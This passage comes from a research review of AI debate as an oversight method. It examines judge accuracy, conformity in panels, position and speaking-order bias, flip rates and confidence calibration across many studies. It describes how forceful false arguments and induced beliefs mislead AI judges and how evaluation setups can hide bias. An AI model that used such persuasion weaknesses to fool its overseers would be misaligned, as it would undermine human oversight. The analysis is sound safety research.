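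In panels of three Claude judges, the debate had again strengthened the induced beliefs, raising accuracy to 97.1% for judges with a true belief and lowering it to 3.9% for those with a false one. Discussion without forced consensus then weakened these beliefs, and the figures moved to 84.7% and 15.3%. The two shifts were almost equal in size, so average accuracy stayed at about 50%, as the urn model would predict.

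Judges moved mainly because they were outnumbered. In the three-judge Claude panels, 25.1% of judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Minority judges often gave way even when they were right:

| Panel, free to disagree | Minority judges who gave up the right answer | Minority judges who adopted the right answer |
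|---|---|---|
| Three Claude judges | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven Claude judges | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive among copies of one model. They also offer the less worrying explanation that judges with a false belief may have held more firmly to their instructions. In one comparison, the minority judges with a true belief reported higher confidence than those with a false one (81.5 against 78.7) but switched positions more often, although the difference in switching could be due to chance. The result still suggests that telling judges how confident their peers are won't help unless they also learn to use that information, as in the training by Zhu and colleagues.

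Increasing a panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference under any of the rules. Voting without discussion gave the three Claude judges 53.8% accuracy after the debate, and weighting the votes by confidence gave 55.3%, but neither was a significant improvement on the vote before the debate. Voting worked much better for people. A majority of human judges was right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% afterwards, or 65.3% afterwards with confidence weighting. Discussion did not improve human judges' accuracy either. Individually, they were right 63.0% of the time before discussion and 62.2% after.

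### Weak judges paired with strong ones

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found no benefit from letting weaker judges learn from stronger ones through debate, among models with up to 14 billion parameters. Three judges decided whether a student model's solution was correct, criticised one another's verdicts for up to five rounds, and took a majority vote if they still disagreed. The best panel of different models scored 3.3 points below its strongest member. Including weaker judges may explain part of that loss, but panels made from a single model also scored at least 0.7 points below that model working alone.

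The judges in this experiment could see a reference answer, so they had little to discuss. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a bare verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives the others nothing to examine, and that a confident mistake can then spread to a judge that was right. Voting hardly helped either. The best of ten three-judge juries scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

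Yang and colleagues reported much larger gains on LLMBar when two judges exchanged rebuttals for up to three rounds. When they paired the smallest Qwen3 model with one of three much stronger judges, accuracy rose by 28.9 to 31.7 points between the first round and the final verdict. Pairs from the same family or pairs of two strong judges gained only 0.5 to 5 points.

Even at face value, these gains don't show that the weak judge contributed anything. Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 together reached 89.7% accuracy, while GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%. The weak judge may have adopted the strong judge's answer.

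Yang and colleagues warn that the gains may not come from discussion. If their program couldn't extract a verdict from a judge's first reply, it recorded a vote for option A, and if it couldn't extract one from a later reply, it kept the previous verdict. It saved neither the raw replies nor a record of these failures. If a small model's first replies were often unreadable, many of its first verdicts were defaults to A. Accuracy could then rise as soon as its replies became readable, without either judge persuading the other.

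Anyone repeating the experiment would need to save every reply and mark the unreadable ones. They could also show some weak judges the strong judge's verdict without its reasons. If those judges improved as much as the ones that saw the reasons, the gain would come from copying a better judge rather than following its arguments.

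## The effect of option position and speaking order

An AI judge's verdict should not depend on whether the correct answer is option A or option B, or on which argument the judge reads first, but it often does. Reordering the same material can turn a correct verdict into an incorrect one, so a judge's accuracy after a debate may partly reflect how the experimenter arranged the prompt.

### Labels, reading order and the chance to reply

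In the question about the supersonic accident, the commercial flight is option A and the test flight is option B. Order could affect the verdict in three ways:

- *Option position*: the judge may favour an answer because it carries the letter A or stands first in the list. This can happen without any debate.
- *Reading order*: the judge may favour the side whose argument it reads first (or last), even if the arguments contain exactly the same words in either order.
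- *The chance to reply*: in a sequential debate, the second speaker can answer an argument its opponent has just made. Its speeches may therefore be better, and a judge that prefers them isn't necessarily biased.

Option position and reading order both cause position bias, and an experimenter can measure each effect by rearranging a finished transcript. The chance to reply to an opponent changes what the debaters write, so measuring its effect requires new debates.

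*An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) examined the effects of option position and speaking order separately, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges. When the experimenters shuffled the answer labels, GPT-3.5 favoured whichever label came second. GPT-4 consistently favoured some labels over others, so the choice of letters can matter too. To test the effect of speaking last, the experimenters drew a sample of 52 debates, with 13 for each combination of closing side and winning side, so the side that spoke last was no more likely to be the true winner.

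### What a swap measures

To swap a debate, the experimenter shows the judge the same arguments twice, once with the true side first and once with it second. If the judge's accuracy is $a_1$ in the first case and $a_2$ in the second, then

$$\text{mean accuracy}=\frac{a_1+a_2}{2},\qquad \text{position bias}=a_1-a_2.$$

Position bias is the judge's accuracy when the true side comes first minus its accuracy when the true side comes second. A positive difference means the judge favours whichever side comes first. A judge that scores 85% with the true side first and 35% with it second has a mean accuracy of 60% and a position bias of 50 points.

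The mean hides how often the judge contradicts itself. Let $c$ be the share of questions it gets right in both orders, $f$ the share on which it picks the first side both times, and $s$ the share on which it picks the second side both times. Then $a_1=c+f$ and $a_2=c+s$, so

$$\text{mean accuracy}=c+\frac{f+s}{2},\qquad \text{position bias}=f-s.$$

The sum $f+s$ is the *flip rate*, the share of questions on which the judge changes its answer after the swap. The table shows three invented judges that each answer 100 questions in both orders.

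| | Right both times | Wrong both times | First side both times | Second side both times | Mean accuracy | Position bias | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the first side | 35 | 15 | 50 | 0 | 60% | 50 points | 50% |
| Ignores order | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 60% | 0 | 0% |
| Erratic | 20 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 60% | 0 | 80% |

The judge in the top row scores 85% when the true side comes first and 35% when it comes second, so it can be right in both orders on at most 35% of the questions. The erratic judge has no position bias on average, yet it changes its answer on 80 questions when the order is swapped. Experimenters therefore need to report the flip rate as well as the difference in accuracy between the two orders.

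Averaging a judge's accuracy over both orders of the sides correctly estimates the accuracy a developer will get by randomizing the order, but it doesn't correct any individual verdict. If the judge changes its verdict when the order is swapped, one verdict is right and the other is wrong, so the question counts as half a point in the average.

To get an answer to that question, the developer can pass it to a person or average the judge's probabilities across the two orders. If the judge gives the commercial flight a 90% chance when that side comes first and 30% when it comes second, the average is 60%, so the combined verdict is the commercial flight. Averaging works well only if order shifts the probabilities by similar amounts in both directions.

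### Swapped answers in the reading experiment

Khan and colleagues kept the letters A and B and the opponent's name out of the debaters' prompts so that they could swap the two sides by relabeling finished arguments instead of generating new ones. Debater A always defended answer A and always came first in the transcript. A swap therefore changed both option position and speaking order, and the results show only their combined effect.

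The accuracy of AI judges could change dramatically when the answer options were swapped. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the largest position bias under direct judgement, consultancy and debate. GPT-4-Turbo's bias was smaller and similar to the human judges'. Khan and colleagues suggest that weaker models may resort to guessing. GPT-4-Base, which lacked the usual chat training, was so biased that it always predicted A.

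To correct for order effects, the researchers had the AI judges read every debate in both orders and averaged the results. They expected GPT-4-Turbo's confidence to be near 50% whenever a swap changed its verdict. Its average confidence was lower in those cases, but in 25% of cases it reversed its verdict and stayed more than 98% confident. Averaging these opposite probabilities gives about 50%, which leaves the developer with no basis for choosing between the two options.

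When Khan and colleagues used only one order, they always put the correct answer first, a detail they shared with Kenton and colleagues for the 2024 study. A judge that favours the first side then scores $a_1$ instead of the mean, so the invented judge above would appear to be 85% accurate.

Kenton and colleagues chose at random which answer came first. They found that using both orders instead of one random order made no significant difference to mean accuracy and slightly reduced the variance. With a random order, the expected accuracy is already the average of the accuracies in the two orders, $(a_1+a_2)/2$, so adding the second order should leave the mean unchanged however biased the judge is. The result therefore doesn't show that their judges were free of position bias. They also generated a new debate for the reverse order, so part of the lower variance may have come from having two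 debates per question.

### Small judges that favour the first argument

Position bias can determine whether a debate appears to help. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, the three small open models read simultaneous debates in both orders. The table shows their accuracy when the system prompt gave them a true belief.

| Judge | Before the debate | After, correct argument first | After, correct argument second | Mean after |
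|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5% | 89.6% | 58.6% | 74.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.0% | 86.5% | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 77.0% | 94.8% | 29.3% | 62.1% |

Gemma chose the argument it read first in about 83% of its verdicts. The chance to reply can't explain this, because the debaters wrote simultaneously and the judges read the same arguments in both orders. If only the debates with the correct argument first were counted, debate would appear to have improved all three judges.

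Argument order also mattered when the induced belief was false. Llama's accuracy rose from 25.2% to 45.8% and Gemma's from 11.3% to 25.0% when the correct argument came first, but neither improved when it came second. Qwen became less accurate in both orders, so position bias can't fully explain the drop.

Larger models can be more sensitive to speaking order than smaller ones. In experiments by Rahman and colleagues, whether the correct debater spoke first affected GPT-4o's accuracy more than Qwen2.5-7B's.

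### The advantage of speaking second

In a sequential debate with three rounds, the first speaker can rebut its opponent only in the last two rounds, while the second speaker can do so in all three and also speaks last.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) treats a large advantage for the last speaker as a sign that a debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. It analyses a simplified debate in which two debaters propose numerical answers and take turns revealing facts to the judge. Suppose that, under optimal play, the judge's final estimate is 0.6 when the side arguing for a higher number speaks last, and 0.4 when the other side does. The gap $\delta$ is 0.2, and the smallest possible error is $\delta/2$, or 0.1, which occurs when the truth lies halfway between the two estimates. Randomising the order makes the contest fair but doesn't remove this error.

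Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, measured the second speaker's advantage on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. Four models debated in pairs, each taking three turns of about 200 words, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged. The researchers ran each debate again with the other model opening, because reordering the speeches in a finished transcript would have put replies before the arguments they answered.

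Each pair of models held 290 debates. If speaking order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 of them, and would win 163 or more only about 2% of the time. In five of the six pairings, all except GPT-o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the second speaker won far more often than expected by chance.

The way the models got their positions may explain part of this advantage. The model that spoke first chose its position after reading a description of a judge whose values conflicted with the model's earlier answers. It often switched to the position that would suit such a judge, although the real judge had no such persona and had instructions to be objective. Many first speakers were therefore arguing against their own earlier answers, and Carro and colleagues found that models were less persuasive when they did so.

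Reversing the speakers didn't always correct for this. If both models preferred the same position, the opener would defend it both times and the second speaker would get the other. A cleaner test would assign the positions and run every debate twice, with each side opening once. The questions also had no correct answers, so the results show who won more often but not how much accuracy a judge might lose.

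*When Order Matters* (2026) studies cooperative discussions in which each model reads the earlier answers before giving its own. Changing the order also changes the content of these discussions, so the study compares mirrored orders with the same models and questions. It reports a bias towards the first speaker. Speaking second is therefore not an advantage in every sequential format.

### A comparison with human judges

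People also favoured the first speaker in an October 2026 experiment. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to each read one debate about a detective story and decide which of two suspects was guilty. Two AI debaters took turns presenting facts, arguing and giving rebuttals, so the second speaker had the last word.

The participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Among the 72 who read an unaltered debate, the figures were 75% and 32%.

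Speaking order may not be the cause. The experiment used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order. The side accusing the culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and those pairs could easily differ in difficulty. Among participants who explained their reasoning, accuracy ranged from 29% for one story to 72% for another.

Liu and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001, but that calculation treats the 369 verdicts as independent and doesn't account for differences between stories. Two of the four stories put the true side first. There are only six ways to choose those two, so even if the order had no effect, they would be the two easiest stories one time in six. Khan and colleagues, who swapped positions within each question, found little position bias when people judged debates.

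### Flip rates of newer judges

Newer AI judges working alone, without a debate, still sometimes change their verdicts when two options swap positions. On LLMBar, a set of paired responses to instructions, Yang and colleagues found a flip rate of 32.0% for Qwen3-1.7B and between 11.7% and 14.7% for four releases of MiniMax's M2 models. The latest release, MiniMax-M2.7, had the 14.7% rate. These rates don't measure the large shifts in accuracy that followed when pairs of judges exchanged rebuttals.

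Across eight judges, accuracy and flip rate had a correlation of −0.957. Part of this follows from arithmetic, since each flip means the judge was wrong in one of the two orders. A judge's mean accuracy therefore can't exceed 100% minus half its flip rate, which is 84% for Qwen3-1.7B. Very accurate judges must have low flip rates, but a judge with a low flip rate can still be wrong in both orders.

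Flip rates also depend heavily on the task. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges on 1,200 pairs of summaries each. When the judges had to pick a winner, their flip rates ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Choosing at random would produce a flip rate of 50%. Some of the summaries may have been about equally good, which would make flips more likely and less harmful than on a question with one right answer.

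*Judging the Judges* (2026) measured a position bias of no more than 0.04 for five judges on the conversational questions of MT-Bench. It also found that swapping positions made three of the judges, including GPT-4o, significantly less accurate on LLMBar. A swap procedure has the judge compare the options in both orders, so it needs a rule for when the two verdicts disagree. A poor rule can lower accuracy. Declaring a tie, for example, discards the right verdict along with the wrong one.

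### Whether discussion amplifies position bias

In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether discussion makes an AI judge more or less sensitive to the order in which it sees two responses. The judge scored both responses, then a critic that had been encouraged to disagree commented on the judge's verdict and gave its own. The judge could then revise its scores, and the exchange ran for three rounds. They measured *position consistency*, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the two responses were swapped.

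The table shows MT-Bench results for some of the pairings. The PINE method removes position bias from a model by changing how the model processes the order of its input. The experimenters applied it to a Qwen model used as a critic.

| Judge | Critic | Before discussion | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 82.1% | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini | 79.3% | 66.7% | 64.8% |
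| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-V3 | 77.2% | 59.4% | 61.7% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | Llama 3.3 70B | 77.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | Qwen with PINE | 79.3% | 81.7% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen with PINE | 81.4% | 80.2% | 82.1% |

With ordinary critics, consistency fell after the first round in all nine pairings on both datasets and didn't recover in later rounds. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies position bias.

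Their measure can't fully support that conclusion, because a verdict can also change for reasons unrelated to order. The models held a new discussion for each order, and a critic that tries to disagree may push the judge in different directions each time. Consistency also fell by broadly similar amounts in tests that changed the length of a response or added a claim about majority opinion, so the discussions may have made verdicts less stable in general. The experimenters could separate the two explanations by running the same order twice and checking how often the verdict changes.

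The PINE critic prevented most of the damage, but discussion with it was sometimes still worse than no discussion. On the second dataset, Llama's consistency fell from 82.3% before discussion to 78.8% after three rounds with that critic.

Ma and colleagues had more success with a *meta-judge*, a model that reads several independent verdicts and then gives its own. With GPT-4o mini as the meta-judge and verdicts from four models, consistency on the second dataset rose from 79.3% to 85.4%. The four models didn't argue with one another, so none could persuade another to abandon a stable answer.

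### The same judge with and without a debate

Khan and colleagues measured position bias for the same judges under direct judgement, consultancy and debate. Human judges were more biased when they answered alone than when they read a debate. Khan and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether debate raises or lowers the bias of AI judges. The comparison covered only 47 questions, too few to reveal a small change in bias.

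Under direct judgement, the swap moves only the answer options, but under debate it also moves the arguments. A larger bias under debate could therefore come from the order in which the judge reads the arguments, even if its preference for a particular option hadn't changed. Ma and colleagues compared the same judge before and after discussion, but their judges took part in the discussion rather than ruling on a debate between two advocates.

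A direct comparison would first have the judge answer each question without a debate, once with the options in each order. The judge would then read each simultaneous debate in four versions, with either answer as option A and either side's argument first. This would show how much of the bias comes from option position and how much from reading order, and whether reading arguments reduces the effect of option position.

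## Changes in the judge's confidence and the explanations for them

A debate can make a judge more or less confident in a verdict without changing the verdict. AI judges are often overconfident, and a debate usually changes their stated confidence less than it changes that of human judges.

### Confidence in the reading experiment

Khan and colleagues compared GPT-4-Turbo's confidence, measured by its token probabilities, with that of their human judges on the same QuALITY transcripts. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident in both debate and consultancy, whether or not the judge could ask questions. The human judges who read the debates were underconfident.

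GPT-4-Turbo was better calibrated on debates in which a human judge had asked questions, but Khan and colleagues doubt that the format was the reason. The model could read the human judge's questions in the transcript, and these may have revealed which side that judge favoured.

An overconfident judge can still be useful if its most confident verdicts are also its most accurate. To test this, Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts below various levels of confidence. At every level, GPT-4-Turbo's remaining verdicts were more accurate under debate than under consultancy. Even its most confident verdicts under consultancy were not very accurate. When the researchers discarded human judges' debate verdicts below 75% confidence, 65% remained and accuracy rose from 88% to 94%. Pooling several human judges' verdicts on each debate and giving confident ones more weight raised accuracy to between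 95% and 98%.

The model and the people may differ partly because they expressed confidence in different ways. People could not go above 95%, so a person who felt certain and was always right would still look underconfident. The model's confidence came from token probabilities, which can get arbitrarily close to 100%. The people had also completed a training phase, after which Khan and colleagues kept 21 of the original 30.

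### Training a judge to give usable probabilities

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the judge's confidence was the debaters' reward, so overconfidence would have interfered with their training. If an overconfident judge is 99.9% sure of a side after one speech and 99.5% sure after a weaker one, the study's reward formula gives a target preference of 50.7% for the better speech, and the debater learns almost nothing from the comparison. If a better-calibrated judge is 85% and 65% sure after the same speeches, the target is 80%.

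Arnesen and colleagues first asked GPT-4-Turbo to write a probability, but its answers were overconfident. They then fine-tuned it on human verdicts to write its confidence, but they got the best calibration from the token probabilities of the debaters' names. Those probabilities had clustered near 0% and 100% before fine-tuning and were more spread out afterwards. On held-out examples, the fine-tuned judge was more accurate and better calibrated in both debate and consultancy.

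The untrained judge's tendency to agree with consultants also limited how confident it could reasonably be. It agreed with them 72% of the time, so it could be right in at most 78% of consultancies, and any average confidence above 78% would be too high.

Fine-tuning can therefore reduce an AI judge's overconfidence. But the fine-tuning changed several things at once, so the improvement doesn't show what had made the original judge overconfident. The training and test examples also came from the same kind of reading task, so the better calibration may not carry over to mathematics or code.

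### Before and after a debate

The table shows the average confidence ratings that Carro and colleagues collected from judges without an induced belief, before and after each debate or consultancy. The gap is average confidence minus accuracy, so a positive number means overconfidence.

| Judge and protocol | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, debate | 87.2 → 87.1 | 84.8% → 90.4% | +2.4 | −3.3 |
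| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 96.1 → 96.9 | 92.9% → 96.0% | +3.1 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 94.6 → 95.4 | 91.8% → 91.3% | +2.8 | +4.1 |
| GPT-4o, debate | 89.5 → 89.8 | 86.4% → 84.8% | +3.1 | +5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 86.0 → 84.7 | 85.3% → 78.9% | +0.8 | +5.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 85.1 → 81.5 | 84.4% → 76.6% | +0.7 | +4.9 |
| Human judges, debate | 58.2 → 67.9 | 41.3% → 57.6% | +16.9 | +10.3 |
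| Human judges, consultancy | 57.4 → 73.4 | 51.3% → 48.8% | +6.2 | +24.6 |

Debate changed the AI judges' average confidence by less than 1.5 points, so most of the change in the gap between their confidence and accuracy came from accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 became less confident after the debates but more overconfident, because its accuracy fell more than its confidence did. GPT-5.2 went from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, though its confidence barely changed.

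These gaps are only a rough measure of calibration. A judge that is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones could have a gap of zero. The expected calibration error is at least the size of the gap and can be much larger.

When the system prompt gave the judges a belief, whether true or false, confidence fell by 1.2 to 8.4 points after the debates in all five proprietary models. With a true belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose to 99.5% while its confidence fell from 86.6 to 80.3, which left it 19 points underconfident. With a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence fell from 94.3 to 87.8 while its accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Both changes improved its calibration, but it was still overconfident by almost 68 points.

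The small open models behaved differently. Gemma-3-4B's average confidence stayed between 93.5 and 99.9 in every condition. Under persona capping with a true belief, its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 28.4% while its confidence rose from 93.8 to 94.3. Qwen2.5-7B became more confident as it adopted a false belief. When Carro and colleagues combined all three methods of inducing the belief, Qwen's accuracy fell from 30.7% to 4.1% and its confidence rose from 93.2 to 98.3.

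### What people's confidence adds

Among the human judges, confidence rose by 10 points after debates and by 16 points after consultancies, even though only debate improved accuracy. Carro and colleagues suggest that the rise under consultancy reflects overconfidence from hearing a case that nobody challenges. When people who had already read a debate discussed it with each other, their confidence also rose, from 65.8 to 71.1, without any gain in accuracy.

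Confidence after a debate still helped to identify the better verdicts. In a pooled sample of human judges, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74.0% of those with a rating of at least 75. Raising the cut-off to 85 left only 27.6% of the verdicts and increased accuracy to just 75.0%, so people who gave a rating of at least 85 were overconfident by 10 points or more on average. Khan's judges may have been underconfident because of training, practice or the 95% limit, so their result doesn't describe human judges in general.

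Rahman and colleagues also found that people who judged their debates about COVID-19 were overconfident, especially when they gave ratings above 80. The Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so people's ratings after consultancy were worse than if they had done that.

Higher accuracy explains only part of debate's lower Brier score. The accuracy term, $a(1-a)$, was about 0.21 for debate and 0.24 for consultancy, which accounts for 0.03 of the 0.10 difference. The rest must come from confidence that matched accuracy more closely or better separated right verdicts from wrong ones. The selection of participants for the debates may also have contributed.

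Confidence also rose among people who were wrong both before and after. For those with mainstream views, it rose by 20.0 points under consultancy and 9.9 under debate. An opponent therefore seems to limit misplaced confidence even when the person's answer stays wrong. Rahman and colleagues report these calibration results only for human judges, so the higher accuracy of their AI judges with personas isn't evidence that those judges were well calibrated.

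### Forceful falsehoods against neutral truths

In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) measured how confident AI judges are when they choose a false answer. For questions from TruthfulQA, they gave one copy of a model the correct answer to explain in a neutral tone. A second copy defended a false answer with forceful, emotional language and could not admit doubt. Neither copy could reply to the other. A third copy read both statements in random order, picked one and rated its confidence from 1 (a random guess) to 5 (absolute certainty).

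They ran this test on five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and set word limits from 30 to 300. Besides the rating, they calculated a confidence from the token probabilities of the two answers. They divided the rating by five and multiplied it by the token-probability confidence. In their example, a rating of 4 and a token-probability confidence of 0.92 give

$$c=\tfrac{4}{5}\times0.92=0.736.$$

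The product is lower than either figure, and it isn't the probability that the judge is right. Agarwal and Khanna use it as a weight in their *confidence-weighted persuasion override rate*:

$$\text{CW-POR}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,c_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i},$$

where $w_i$ is 1 if the judge picks the false answer to question $i$ and 0 otherwise. Without the weights, this is simply the share of questions the judge gets wrong.

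Suppose a judge gets three of ten questions wrong. If its combined confidence is 0.8 on each right answer and 0.4 on each wrong one, the rate is $1.2/6.8$, or about 18%. If its combined confidence is 0.8 on all ten answers, the rate is 30%.

The rate is also 30% if the judge's confidence is 0.2 throughout, because multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change the rate. Agarwal and Khanna interpret a high rate as a sign of confident mistakes, but an unsure judge that is often wrong can produce the same rate. Researchers can learn about the judge's confidence by comparing this rate with the ordinary error rate. It is higher when the judge is more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, and lower when the judge is less confident in its wrong answers.

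For most of the models, the weighted rate was lowest when answers had a limit of 90 to 120 words. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that shorter answers contain too little detail and that longer ones leave more room for rhetoric. At higher limits, the rate rose again for Mistral 7B but stayed fairly low for Phi-4 14B. Most models also had higher rates on TruthfulQA's ordinary questions than on those designed to be adversarial.

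Token-probability confidence was usually higher for right choices than for wrong ones. The judges' ratings often followed the same pattern, but Phi-4 gave fairly high ratings even when it was wrong. As the answers got longer, Llama and Qwen 14B still made wrong choices, but with less confidence.

This experiment doesn't show whether reading the arguments raised or lowered confidence, because Agarwal and Khanna report no condition without arguments. Some judges may have already believed the falsehood, since TruthfulQA is built around common misconceptions. The two sides also had different instructions, so a forceful tone always came with a false answer and a neutral tone with a true one. The results therefore can't separate the effect of tone from the appeal of the answer itself.

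### How two strong cases can lower confidence

One possible reason for a fall in confidence is that a debate gives the judge a serious argument against an answer it already favoured. The following illustration uses invented numbers. A judge starts with 90% confidence in the right answer, which is odds of 9:1. It thinks the case for that answer favours it by 3:1, but thinks the opposing case favours the wrong answer by 6:1. If it treats the two cases as separate pieces of evidence, the odds become

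$$\frac{9}{1}\times\frac{3}{1}\times\frac{1}{6}=\frac{4.5}{1}.$$

At odds of 4.5:1, the judge is 82% confident. It still gives the right verdict, but is less sure than before. If it heard only the true side, the odds would be 27:1 and its confidence would be 96%.

The same calculation has a different effect on a judge that starts out unsure. The table shows confidence in the right answer for the same perceived strengths.

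| Starting confidence | True side only | False side only | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 60% | 82% |
| 60% | 82% | 20% | 43% |

A judge with 20% confidence in the right answer would choose the wrong one with 80% confidence. So if the consultant is right half the time, consultancy raises the unsure judge's average confidence in its verdict from 60% to 81%. A debate lowers it slightly, from 60% to 57%. The average confidence of the judge that starts at 90% falls to 78% under consultancy and 82% after a debate.

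This resembles two of the results from Carro and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4's confidence started at about 85 and fell more under consultancy than under debate. People's confidence started below 60 and rose under both protocols, but more under consultancy. The rise under debate is consistent with the rule if people found one side clearly stronger.

The match is only suggestive, because the same explanation could produce many other patterns with suitable numbers. The average for consultancy combines consultants who supported the judge's first answer with those who opposed it. If the explanation is right, the judge's confidence should rise with the first group and fall with the second, so researchers should report the two groups separately. They could also show judges each side's case alone and then both together, to test whether the separate changes in odds predict the combined change.

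Some of the AI results are also a problem for this explanation. Four of the five proprietary models barely changed their confidence after debates when they had no induced belief, even though they had read a determined defence of the other answer. Perhaps the arguments for the two answers seemed equally strong, or perhaps a model's stated rating responds weakly to changes in what it computes, but nobody has tested which explanation is correct.

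A judge that interpreted evidence correctly would not, on average, lose confidence in right answers, because evidence should favour the truth more often than falsehood. But a judge in an assigned debate may lose confidence even when the case against its answer is weak, if it treats the presence of an advocate for the other answer as evidence.

### Assertive tone

A different explanation is that judges take an assertive tone as a sign of knowledge, which would raise their confidence in whichever side sounds surer. Tone is distinct from the debater's own confidence in its side, since a model can sound certain of an answer it would reject if it had a choice.

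The results from Agarwal and Khanna are compatible with this idea but don't test it. A direct test would present the same facts for each answer, true or false, once in a neutral tone and once in a forceful one. If tone matters, the judge should choose the forcefully argued answer more often or with more confidence, whether or not it is true. When both sides are forceful, the effects should roughly cancel out.

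Emotional rhetoric is probably not the main cause in every debate. Rahman and colleagues had two AI models label the persuasion strategies in their COVID-19 transcripts. The most common strategy was conflicting evidence, which both models found for 67% of the claims in debates. Appeals to empathy, rapport and personal stories were rare. The speakers could still have presented evidence in an overconfident tone, which these labels don't measure.

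### Claims the judge can't check

Judges may also become overconfident because they believe claims that nobody has verified. Khan and colleagues' AI judges occasionally trusted unverified quotations, but the researchers did not measure how this affected the judges' confidence. If this trust causes overconfidence, a false quotation should raise the judge's confidence in the wrong answer even when the program has marked it as unverified. An experimenter could test this by comparing the judge's confidence when the same quotation is marked as verified, marked as unverified, or left out.

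The consultancy results loosely fit this explanation. GPT-4-Turbo's confidence was particularly unreliable in consultancy, where no opponent can point out an invented or misleading quotation. But the model's tendency to agree with a lone speaker could produce the same pattern without any such quotations.

A judge can also become less confident when it cannot verify a claim. In the board-game project, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet doubted a rule that had not been quoted, though this example does not show how common such hedging is. If hedging contributes to the drop in confidence, confidence should recover when the judge receives the complete rules and the arguments stay the same.

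The verdict prompt in the study by Carro and colleagues also barred judges from checking claims against general knowledge. If being unable to verify claims always made judges hedge, all five proprietary models should have become less confident. Without an induced belief, only Claude Sonnet 4 clearly did, and only by 1.4 points. The other models may have used their general knowledge anyway.

### Entrenched beliefs

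If a judge uses a debate to find support for what it already believes, it should become more confident in verdicts that match the belief, whether those verdicts are right or wrong. Carro and colleagues tested part of this prediction in their panels of AI judges, before the judges conferred. The judges were 4 to 13 points more confident in verdicts that matched the induced belief than in those that contradicted it. In a regression that included both agreement with the belief and correctness, agreement added 10.0 points of confidence and correctness added only 3.5.

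They also measured how well confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones, using a statistic called AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means confidence separates them perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.89 for judges with a true belief, but between 0.10 and 0.37 for judges with a false one. At 0.10, a wrong verdict has higher confidence than a right one about 90% of the time. A developer who kept only these judges' most confident verdicts would therefore lower accuracy.

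Greater confidence in verdicts that matched the belief would be enough to produce a high AUROC when the belief was true, because those verdicts were right, and a low AUROC when it was false. The high scores with a true belief therefore don't show that those judges could recognise their own mistakes.

Discussion among the judges removed most of this information. After discussion, AUROC was 0.44 for panels of three Claude judges and 0.48 for panels of seven, compared with 0.59 and 0.61 for the mixed panels. Average confidence rose by 0.5 to 1.6 points during discussion but remained below its level before the debate. In the Claude panels, judges who kept their answer became more confident, and those who changed it became less confident.

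Entrenchment explains why judges are more confident in some verdicts than in others, but not why confidence fell after the debates. Claude and GPT-5.2 chose answers that matched their induced belief more often than before the debates, but gave lower confidence ratings. Qwen fits the explanation better, because it gave more false verdicts and became more confident in them.

The instructions to keep the assigned belief and to revise it for good reasons conflict, which may partly explain both patterns. A judge might give higher ratings to answers that fit its role, but lower its ratings overall because of the conflict. If so, confidence should not fall when the belief comes without an instruction to keep it. The small changes in models with no induced belief are consistent with this explanation, but those models also started out with more accurate answers.

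### Effects of how researchers ask

The way researchers measure confidence can change the result without any change in how convincing the judge finds the arguments. Arnesen and colleagues found that, after they trained their judge, its token probabilities were better calibrated than its written confidence. The two measures can also differ in untrained judges, as they did when Phi-4 made mistakes.

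Carro and colleagues' comparison of confidence before and after a debate has the same weakness. Before the debate, judges were asked for an answer and a rating. Afterwards, they were told to analyse the arguments step by step and explain their reasoning before answering. Writing out objections to both sides might lower a rating even without a debate. If so, judges' ratings should fall by about as much when they answer the second prompt without a transcript, but nobody has reported testing this.

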